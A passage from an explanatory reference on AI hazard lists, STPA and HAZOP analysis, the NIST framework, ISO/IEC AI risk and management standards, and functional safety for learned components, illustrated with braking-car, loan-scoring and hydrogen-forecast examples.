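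Here "hazard" has yet another meaning, a circumstance that makes the system lose information. ISO 21448 would class most of these entries as triggering conditions, because they expose a weakness that the system already has. The pedestrian fault has no direct entry because it lies in how developers assembled the training data, and the list describes difficult scenes.

The work took a year, and at least three authors covered each part of the model. The 884 combinations produced 947 entries because some had several meanings, while others meant nothing to anybody. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over other methods because it works when little is known about a system at the start and because the guide words prompt ideas. However, *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the result depends greatly on the analysts' ability and on how well they work together.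 *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) makes the same point about a related guide-word method for a medical robot.

### Checking test datasets against the list

A list of difficult scenes can show what a test dataset lacks. Zendel and colleagues tried this on stereo vision, in which software works out distances from the images of two side-by-side cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the list's 947 entries not applicable and 106 impossible to decide from the images alone, which left 289 relevant hazards. They then searched three popular datasets for at least one example of each.

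The two Middlebury datasets, which show indoor scenes, contained 34 and 57 of the 289 hazards, or 12% and 20%. KITTI, filmed from a car on real streets, contained 76, or 26%, and had about eight times as many images as either Middlebury dataset. All three lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the camera sensor, so an algorithm could score well on all of them without being tested under those conditions.

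The experts also outlined the affected areas in the images so that the researchers could test whether the hazards affected the accuracy of stereo algorithms. The researchers ran six algorithms on each dataset. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than across the whole image, by a factor of between 1.05 and 2.23. The KITTI results are less reliable because fewer than half of that dataset's pixels had reference measurements. The study also had no comparison group of experts who had never seen the list, and such experts might have outlined the same difficult areas.

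Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reported that analysts using the first method could read the same general entry in considerably different ways. The team therefore rewrote the list for stereo vision, described as precisely as possible what an image must show to match an entry, and removed duplicates. This reduced about 750 candidate entries to 117. At least two people then analysed each of five groups of datasets.

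No group contained more than 16 of the 117 hazards. Together the groups contained 48 different hazards, or 41%, and 50 did not appear at all. The remaining 19 seem to be entries that the analysts set aside, for example because they disagreed or had no reference measurements. The missing hazards include a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera, a rainbow and a sensor that is slightly out of focus. None of these is unusual for a car that spends ten years outdoors, and the maker of the next dataset can use each entry to decide what to photograph. This is the best practical result from any of the five lists.

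The two studies also show that a coverage percentage means little by itself. KITTI covered 26% of the relevant hazards in the first study. In the second, two KITTI datasets together covered 14 of 117, or 12%. The percentage fell because the entries had become more specific and the analysts now required the affected area to be large enough to matter. Coverage figures are useful for comparing datasets under the same list and rules, but if a supplier claims to have tested 70% of all hazards, a buyer learns almost nothing from that figure without seeing the list.

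### How much of the field does one list cover?

Slattery and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether hazard lists agree. The average document in their collection covers 8 of the 24 risk subdomains, and individual documents cover between 1 and 20, so even the fullest leaves out four. System safety and socioeconomic harm each appear in more than 75% of the documents, but risks from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

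Some of these gaps are deliberate, since a document about language models has no reason to cover every AI risk, but the figures do not distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights. The results also depend on how the search was done. Slattery and colleagues screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, added documents that experts recommended, and left out anything not in English or limited to a single sector. The nine Bosch concerns would probably not qualify. The team did not have two people extract and code every entry independently, and it has not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories.

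The lists also differ on when problems arise. In the MIT database, 62% of the coded risks occur after deployment and 13% before it, whereas 21 of the 24 AI hazards first arise during scoping, data preparation or modelling. These figures can both be right because the 24 hazards are root causes, while many of the MIT entries are effects. For example, a team may collect biased data months before the resulting system treats an applicant unfairly. But a company that counted entries to decide where to spend its safety budget would reach opposite conclusions from the two lists.

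Combining all the lists does not guarantee a complete one. Slattery and colleagues adapted their 24 subdomains until the risks in the documents they had collected fit. A document that covers 20 of them therefore covers 20 topics that other people thought of. If everyone has overlooked a hazard, it is missing from both the documents and the subdomains used to assess them.

Steimers and Schneider ran into this difficulty when they drew up a list of sources of risk from the research literature. They compared it with work on quality assurance, certification, draft EU legislation and international standards, and after this the technical part of the list looked complete. They then applied the list to several fatal accidents of recent years to see whether a risk assessment based on it would have had to address what the investigators found. The list lacked one important source of risk, weaknesses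 in the hardware, which they then added. However, accident reports can only be used to find hazards that have already hurt someone.

A rough estimate of what is still missing is possible if two analysts search independently. Suppose one finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's hazards. If that analyst finds half of all hazards, there are about 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 in total. Together the two have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten remain. (The numbers are invented, but ecologists count animals in much the same way.)

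The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both analysts find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap, so the number missing is probably higher than estimated. The calculation works even less well for published lists, because their compilers read one another's lists, and wide agreement may only mean that they share sources.

### The case against lists

Willers and colleagues give a reason to think that no list of conditions can be complete for a neural network. People describe a scene in terms of daylight, weather and the appearance of objects, while the network responds to patterns in pixel values, so a team can cover every condition it can name and still miss a pattern that affects the network's output. As a second step, they suggest using another network to compress each image into a few numbers, then searching that simplified space for kinds of image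 that the team's collection lacks. This can find gaps that nobody has a name for, but it cannot turn those unnamed gaps into entries on a list.

Interactions between hazards are a more practical problem, because a list normally presents one hazard at a time and accidents often require two or more. CV-HAZOP has a separate part for groups of objects, so it includes some interactions within a scene. But its 884 combinations form 390,286 pairs (884 × 883 ÷ 2), which would take more than 440 years to check at the original pace of 884 a year. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture interactions between risks, or how likely and severe each risk is.

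Hazard lists also go out of date. The nine Bosch concerns of 2020 grew to fourteen in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), which refined and extended earlier work. Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts the CV-HAZOP checklist at over 1,000 entries. The MIT database began with 43 documents and had 74 by the end of 2025. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and wrote that new risks emerged almost daily while they worked, much faster than standards changed. This is an impression rather than a count, and some of those risks may be old ones in a new product. Still, it suggests that auditors should be concerned about a list without a date and a maintainer.

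The remaining objection is that lists encourage people to tick boxes. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A company could write 24 such paragraphs without running any tests. None of the works behind these lists measures how often that happens. But the stereo vision study shows that a tick can be ambiguous even when everyone is honest, since two careful analysts could understand the same entry differently.

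### Starting from the parts or from the accident

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part could fail, work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and ask how anyone would notice it. They often rate each failure by how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings to decide which failure to tackle first. In the braking car, this works well for a broken camera cable or a stuck valve. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why the neural network is harder to analyse. Engineers can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they cannot easily break a modern neural network into parts in this way.

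System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accident and works down. It treats safety as a matter of control: an accident can happen because some controller, human or machine, gives the wrong command at the wrong time, even though every part works. For the braking car, the four steps could look like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to someone on the road or in a vehicle. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, for example a car moving towards a pedestrian with too little room to stop. Guide 51's closest term is "hazardous situation".
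2. **Draw the control structure.** The brake controller sends commands to the brakes. The camera and the neural network give it information about people ahead. The driver can press either pedal, and sees and feels what the car is doing.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For every command, the team asks whether harm could result if it is absent, if it is present, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The car might not brake for a pedestrian. It might brake hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the road.
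4. **Find scenarios that explain each unsafe command.** These can involve the controller, its information, the brakes or the people around them.

The brakes can release early even when no cable has broken and the software has followed its design. Hard braking makes the front of the car dip and tilts the camera down, so a nearby pedestrian's head disappears from the top of the picture. The network learned from pictures of whole people, so it no longer detects the pedestrian, and the controller releases the brakes. The driver felt the car slow down and has left the brake pedal alone. The team could add a rule that, once the car brakes for a person, the brakes stay on until the car has stopped or a second sensor confirms that the road is clear.

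This invented scenario would be difficult to find from a list of AI hazards. "Insufficient data representation" covers pictures of people without visible heads, but someone would have to consider the camera, the brakes and the driver together to realise that the car's braking produces such pictures. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly recommends considering the entire system before focusing the hazard analysis on the AI component.

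STPA can also miss hazards. It does not cover anything that the team leaves out of the control diagram, such as the technician who replaces the windscreen and mounts the camera at a slightly different angle. It covers discrimination only if someone names unfair treatment as a loss in the first step. The third step depends on a short set of prompts that work much like HAZOP's guide words. The fourth requires people who know why a neural network might stop detecting a pedestrian, which is the kind of knowledge that AI hazard lists contain.

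Wisakanto and colleagues criticise assessors for concentrating on commonly cited hazards, but their own method also relies on an inventory. It starts with a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. This should identify hazards that nobody has cited before, but only within the taxonomy's categories.

### Lists as a minimum

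Defenders of lists can concede most of these objections and still argue that a list is a good minimum. An auditor who receives only the results of a brainstorming session cannot tell whether the team considered data drift and dismissed it, or never thought of it. A team working from a published list has to answer every entry. Bagehorn and colleagues describe companies using the Atlas in this way. The companies plan measures for the risks that matter to their project and can record which ones do not apply. Wrong answers, such as the power-grid team's decision to exclude attacks, then stay on file.

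Specialists can also build on a minimum list. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, takes its broad set of topics from the MIT domains and regroups them into risks from the AI system, from the surgeon who uses it, and from the way a hospital introduces it. It adds its own point that risks can arise from the interplay of all three, not just from a single point of failure.

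It is much less certain how many more hazards a team finds by using a list. In both stereo vision studies, the analysts used the checklist, and nobody compared their results with those of unaided experts or a team using STPA. Steimers and Schneider found a gap when they checked their own list against accidents, but this did not show how other people would perform with the list. Bagehorn and colleagues used a language model to select the Atlas entries that fit a project, but did not report how many relevant entries it missed. There is therefore better evidence that lists make an analysis easier to audit than that they make it more thorough.

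The two approaches work well together for a system that can injure people. A team can first use STPA to find where a wrong output would be dangerous, then check an AI hazard list for reasons the output might be wrong. For the braking car, the team would identify the early release of the brakes in the first step, then ask which kinds of pictures were missing from the network's training data.

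## What do the general AI risk and management standards ask for?

A hazard list only helps if somebody is responsible for working through it and acting on the results. Four general documents cover how organisations in any sector can manage this work: ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They leave most technical decisions to the organisation, including how good a system has to be.

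| Document | Subject | Status | Certificate? | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risk | Guidance | No | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Governing all of an organisation's AI work | Requirements | Yes | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One AI system's impact on people and society | Guidance | No | 2025 |
| NIST framework | AI risks to people, organisations and society | Voluntary | No | 1.0 (2023), under revision |

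### ISO/IEC 23894 and its risk sources

ISO/IEC 23894, first published in February 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), applies the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024) is the identical European edition. A lender that wants to score loan applications with a model would first decide how much risk it can accept, for instance how many wrongful refusals. It would then identify, assess and treat the risks, and monitor and record the results. Any organisation can customise the guidance (OECD, 2026). A lender that skips a step breaks no requirement, and nobody can be certified for following the standard (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

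An annex lists seven risk sources, here with examples from lending:

- Complexity of the environment: a recession changes who can repay.
- Lack of transparency and explainability: staff cannot tell why the model gave someone a low score.
- Level of automation: the model refuses applicants without a person looking at the case.
- Sources related to machine learning: the training data contains errors or leaves out some kinds of applicant.
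- System hardware issues: a server fails and some applications go unscored.
- System life cycle issues: nobody is responsible for updating the model after its launch.
- Technology readiness: the lender adopts a new method before anyone knows its weaknesses.

An annex to 42001 has the same seven headings. ISO calls both annexes "informative", which means that they contain no requirements. An organisation has to identify its risks under 42001, but it can use any list it likes.

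Five of the seven closely match entries in Steimers and Schneider's list. The seven are much broader than the 24 AI hazards, and one heading, machine learning, covers most of what can go wrong with data. A lender could write a sensible paragraph under that heading without checking for incorrect labels. The annexes help divide up the work, but the people doing it will need a more detailed list.

### The NIST framework

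NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities, procedures and culture throughout the organisation. The other three can apply to a single system. Under "map", the lender would describe what the model is for, who applies for loans and how a refusal affects them. Under "measure", it would test the model and track the risks it has found. Under "manage", it would decide which risks to tackle first, act on them and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

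According to the unofficial summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the framework's functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The framework is voluntary, so a lender that works through only ten subcategories can still write that it "uses the NIST framework". Customers should therefore ask which subcategories the lender worked through.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It suggests actions for 12 risks:

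- information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation (invented facts)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human–AI configuration, such as relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts from other suppliers

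Few of these risks matter for a model that only produces a credit score. If the lender adds a chatbot that explains refusals, confabulation becomes a serious risk, because the chatbot could give an applicant a reason that had nothing to do with the score.

NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists version 1.0 of the framework as under revision. It also announces a profile for critical infrastructure, for which NIST released a concept note in April 2026. Some of the revision is political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction doesn't name the generative AI profile, but two of the profile's 12 risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, concern the same subjects.

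An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework under its old name.

### Can anyone measure trustworthiness?

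NIST divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics. It does not prescribe a test for any of them, and neither do the ISO/IEC documents. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, observe that such frameworks typically lack a common set of metrics, while research on benchmarks has plenty of metrics with little connection to governance. For the loan model, a lender could use measures like these:

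| NIST characteristic | Possible measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Predicted against actual default rate | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Safe | No direct test; the lender could count cases of severe hardship | Harm that nobody reports |
| Secure and resilient | Share of simulated attacks that succeed; time to recover | Attacks the testers did not think of |
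| Accountable and transparent | Share of decisions traceable to a model version and a responsible person | Whether the decisions were right |
| Explainable and interpretable | Whether the score changes when the factor given as the reason changes | Whether applicants understand the reason |
| Privacy-enhanced | How often an attacker can tell that someone's record was in the training data | Other ways of leaking data |
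| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Gaps in refusal or error rates between groups | Other definitions of fairness |

Raza and colleagues convert such results into bands from 0 to 4 and report eight dimensions separately, so that a high score on one cannot hide a failure on another. Some results override the rest. For example, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more gets a safety band of 0, whatever its other safety results. They have not yet validated the scheme in practice, and a different threshold would be just as easy to defend. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), is pessimistic about measurement in general because people interpret the underlying concepts so differently.

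Fairness is the clearest case, because there the disagreement is mathematical. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whom the model expects to default. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable applicants whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of future defaulters whom it accepts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who really would have defaulted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an identity, which Chouldechova published in 2017, that ties them together for any model:

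FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, where a given score means the same probability in either group. The simulation is not about loans, and its base rates of 50% and 30% would ruin a real lender, but the arithmetic carries over:

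| | Group A, usual cut-off | Group B, usual cut-off | Group B, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants refused (FPR) | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Future defaulters accepted (FNR) | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted (PPV) | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

For group B at the usual cut-off, the identity gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.315/0.685 × 0.474 ≈ 0.093, which matches the 9.3% in the table. With one cut-off for everyone, refused applicants are about equally likely to be unreliable in both groups, but reliable applicants in group A are almost three times as likely to be refused as those in group B.

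The stricter cut-off for group B makes the error rates nearly equal by refusing many more of the reliable people in that group. Nobody in group A benefits, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%. A lender could therefore meet a target for equal error rates in a way that few applicants would call fair. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the lender has to choose the measure and justify it.

### A loan-scoring model under ISO/IEC 42001

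ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023. It has the same structure as the ISO standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), with requirements in clauses 4 to 10. The lender and its figures below are invented.

The lender first works out whom its AI systems affect and what those people expect. Senior managers must then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, according to *ISO 42001 AI Management System*, a guide from the certification consultancy CertPro. This lender's policy is that a member of staff reviews every refusal and that reliable applicants should have similar chances of approval whatever group they belong to. A policy with neither promise would also have met ISO 42001.

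**Risk assessment.** The team notices that its training data covers only people who received loans. Nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid, so the model may repeat the lender's past mistakes without the test results showing it.

Under the organisational definition of risk, which 42001 shares with ISO 31000, the lender might rank wrongful refusals as a low risk, because each one costs it only the profit on one loan. But 42001 also requires the lender to assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. This makes the applicants harder to overlook, though it does not settle how much weight they get. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing these consequences, including how to document the system's intended uses, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affects, and the likely benefits and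 harms.

**Controls.** An annex to 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a software vendor's guide. The controls cover areas such as policy, roles, data, the system's life cycle, information for users, and suppliers. Unlike the annex of risk sources, this one is binding, but only in that the lender must compare its own measures with all 38 controls and justify including or omitting each one in a "Statement of Applicability".

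Under one control, the lender must define its own data quality requirements and make sure the data meets them. The lender also decides to test the model every three months and to allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. The standard gives no such figures.

The lender audits itself, and its managers review the results. An outside certification body then examines the documents and checks whether the staff follow them. If the auditor finds records of only two of the year's four fairness tests, that is a nonconformity the lender has to correct.

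Suppose the lender had set its limit at 20 points, carried out all four tests and recorded a gap of 17.4 points each time, as in the simulation with one cut-off. The auditor could ask how that limit fits the promise in the policy, but the standard gives no figure that the auditor could use to overrule it. If the lender had never made the promise, the auditor would have even less to object to.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covered four named AI services, so customers who use any other service should check the scope. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set additional requirements for the bodies that issue 42001 certificates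 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### Certifying a process and certifying a product

The certificate is evidence that the lender has a working process for governing its AI. The lender has a policy and someone responsible for it, it has assessed its risks by a defined method, and an outsider has checked a sample of the records. This has some value for an applicant, since a lender without such a process might not notice a faulty model for years.

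The certificate does not establish that this model is accurate, safe or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes extending the audit to AI in physical systems such as vehicles, states that 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Certifying the product would require testing the model itself against a limit that the lender had not chosen. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire about the technical properties of a single system. It also warns that a 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act, for which Europe has written a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

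Critics conclude that a process standard can certify a bad product if its maker documents it well. The lender with the 20-point limit is an example. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for AI risk, adds that 42001 has neither a technical classification of AI failures nor a way to score how exposed a particular system is. Two certified lenders could therefore run models of very different quality, and an applicant could not tell from the certificates which was better. RAi UK also reports that many AI professionals regard governance as an unwelcome burden, an attitude that does little to encourage them to look for problems the auditor has not asked about.

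Defenders reply that a process can be audited even where nobody yet knows how to test the product. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* argues that management systems are especially important because nobody can predict all outcomes at the design stage. DNV has an interest in this argument because it sells certification. RAi UK, which does not sell certification, reports a related difficulty. Assessors have made good progress with conventional machine learning systems that work under defined conditions, but general-purpose models are much harder to certify because of their range of possible uses. A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the lender retrains its model every month, a product certificate could be out of date within weeks, while a procedure for testing each new version would still apply.

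The lack of test methods is a poor reason to certify only the process for credit scoring, though it is a much stronger reason for a new kind of AI agent. Lenders have long known how to compare predicted with actual defaults, and the fairness measures above are simple to calculate once the lender has the data. Bank supervisors can also check more than the process. A 2026 framework for US bank examiners from the OCC, a federal regulator, covers credit decisions and includes testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, in which people outside the development team question the model.

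As a compromise, *CEDAR-42001* proposes leaving the auditor's finding as it is and adding a separate diagnosis of the technical system. It applies the method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, but this cannot show that the additional diagnosis would have prevented anything.

### Uptake and effects

The unofficial reference page *ISO/IEC 42001* reported in early 2026 that no amendment or revision of the 2023 text was planned for the year. Europe has been slower to adopt 42001 than 23894. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that the draft went out for comment in November 2025, with publication scheduled for January 2028.

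Reliable figures on uptake are only starting to appear. Accredited certification began in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for accountability in applications of language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin. In October 2026, the international accreditation body Global ACI announced its *ISO Survey 2025*, the first to cover ISO 42001. The survey counts certificates from accredited certifiers that were valid at the end of 2025. ISO 9001 had about 1.6 million.

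Evidence about effects is even weaker. *CORTEX* cites early studies that link adoption of 42001 to better organisational practices and readiness for digital change, but these are benefits to the organisation. A lender could gain all of them while its model kept refusing loans to people who should get them. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the British arm of the logistics company TVS built its AI management system on top of its existing information security management system. This makes it plausible that a company can integrate the two, but it is one company's account of its own work.

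Comparing certified and uncertified companies would not show whether certification reduces faults in their models either. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that organisations without ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 may lack regular reviews and formal risk management, and so need more time and effort to prepare. Companies that get certified early are therefore likely to have been well run already, and their models might have had fewer faults even without the certificate.

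## What do functional safety standards add when AI can injure people?

Functional safety standards deal with one protective function in one machine and require stronger evidence the more harm a failure could do. They therefore come closer than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to showing whether a car will brake for a pedestrian. However, engineers wrote them for circuits and hand-written software, and ISO and IEC only began publishing documents devoted to AI in functional safety in 2024.

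### Why learned components fit badly

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 applies the same approach to cars. IEC 61508 ranks ways of reducing risk in the same order as the machinery directive, and functional safety belongs to the second step, protective devices. A protective device, such as a valve that shuts when gas leaks, performs a "safety function" by bringing a machine into a safe state, or keeping it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens.

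A safety function can stop working because of a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out relay, or a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in design or manufacture and disappears only when someone corrects it. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Engineers limit them by specifying in advance what the software must do and checking each stage of the work against that specification.

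ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, explains why this fails for machine learning. A learned function's behaviour comes mainly from data. A programmer can specify that a car must brake when its radar reports an obstacle less than 20 metres ahead, and a reviewer can check the code. But nobody can specify in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on pictures instead. If none of the pictures shows a person in a wheelchair, the network can learn its examples perfectly and still miss a wheelchair user on the road.

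More data does not necessarily help. ISO/IEC warn that adding examples of common situations can bias a model against rare but real ones. A model that keeps learning in operation also moves further from the tested version.

Testing alone cannot make up for the missing specification. Suppose a system is allowed at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and realistic test conditions, and the count starts again whenever the team retrains the network. For conventional software, assessors rely heavily on evidence about how people wrote and checked the code.

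Some functional safety standards forbid AI. In Britain, according to the IET, developers can argue from first principles that a system is safe where no recognised standard or code of practice exists. The IET recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and there is uncertainty.

### Sorting AI by its place in the safety system

TR 5469 offers a classification with two axes. One is the usage level, which depends on how directly the AI can affect a safety function. The examples here are invented:

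| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system | A network detects a pedestrian and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside such a system without making its decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the software that decides when to brake |
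| B2 | Helps in development only, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI cruise control keeps a longer distance, so the conventional emergency brake acts less often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A voice assistant runs on its own computer |

The other axis is the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. This is plausible for a model with a few parameters that follows known physics. Existing standards cover only part of the work for Class II, and existing techniques are inadequate for Class III. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the scheme.

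The pedestrian detector is at level A1. It cannot be in Class I because no complete specification of a pedestrian exists. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in Class II or III, since that depends on how much they trust the available test methods. Better test methods could therefore improve its class without any change to the network.

TR 5469 also lists six risk factors, its term for what this reference calls AI hazards: the level of automation and control, transparency and explainability, the environment, malicious inputs, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. All six have counterparts in Steimers and Schneider's list, which also includes fairness and privacy. Those two have no heading of their own in TR 5469. The omission follows from a definition of harm as narrow as Guide 51's, but it is still risky because a detector that works worse for some people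 can injure them.

ISO/IEC describe three arrangements that engineers can combine when a design needs protection against a faulty model. A detection mechanism can switch to a conventional backup when it finds a problem. A supervising function can keep the AI's output within safe limits. Several different models can also do the same job while another component compares their outputs to detect disagreements.

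### A hydrogen forecast beside a conventional shutdown

Flehmig and colleagues applied the classification to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen that leaks into a closed compartment can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. A conventional controller stops the refuelling when sensors detect that level. Shutdowns are disruptive and costly, so the researchers designed an AI system that forecasts how the gas will spread, giving operators time to ventilate the compartment or slow the flow before the gas reaches 4%.

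Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range as well as a best estimate, then forecasts the concentration at different points. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long.

The concentration forecasts were wrong by 1.8 percentage points on average when given the true size of the leak, and by 2.5 points when given the estimated size, which is all that is available in operation. An error of 2.5 points is large compared with the 4% limit, although measured concentrations went up to 31% and the error near the limit may be smaller. The 95% ranges were conservative, containing 99% of the readings, but they were 12.8 points wide on average, so a single range can run from no danger to three times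 the limit.

Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D. It only gives advice, which a person can choose to follow, and the conventional controller shuts everything down at the limit regardless of the AI's forecast. They write that data-driven models cannot yet achieve the low failure rates that safety-related systems require, which is a good reason to keep this model out of the shutdown.

However, level C seems a better fit. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecast is meant to avoid shutdowns. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, and leaks reach the limit ten times a year. The expected number of failures is then 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year. If good forecasts let operators prevent half of these events, it falls to 0.005. If forecasts are too low and operators leave the ventilation off,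 there might be twenty events a year, which gives 0.02. The risk is four times higher in the worst case than in the best, even though the controller is the same.

The separation therefore protects the controller, but the forecast can still cause harm. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to help develop the system or be trained in interpreting its uncertainty, but they tested the models on recorded data, without operators.

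Experience in service might one day supply the missing evidence. Functional safety standards let engineers reuse software that is "proven in use" if they document the conditions of use and a sufficiently low failure rate, and show that any new conditions introduce no dangerous faults. How to apply this to AI is an open question. Flehmig and colleagues suggest treating the training data as the record of permitted conditions, with manual supervision for leaks above 1 gram per second, where data is sparse. They also expect to retrain the models for each new shape of compartment, so a good record on one ship would provide little evidence about the next.

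### The successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and will set them. ISO/IEC first planned a single document but deleted that project in May 2024, and the work now has three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, and Part 2 gives guidance.

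Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Flehmig and colleagues also describe TS 22440 as a committee draft in their 2026 paper. For now, TR 5469 describes the difficulties that developers of level A1 systems face, but they have no general AI requirements to follow.

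### Three standards for one car

Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), where C3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development must be. If neither severity nor controllability is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For a total of 6 or less, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

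*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) shows how a dangerous AI component can end up with a QM rating. Its example is a feature that steers the car while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The feature may only operate on motorways, and an AI component determines whether the car is on one. The component mistakes a similar road next to a motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

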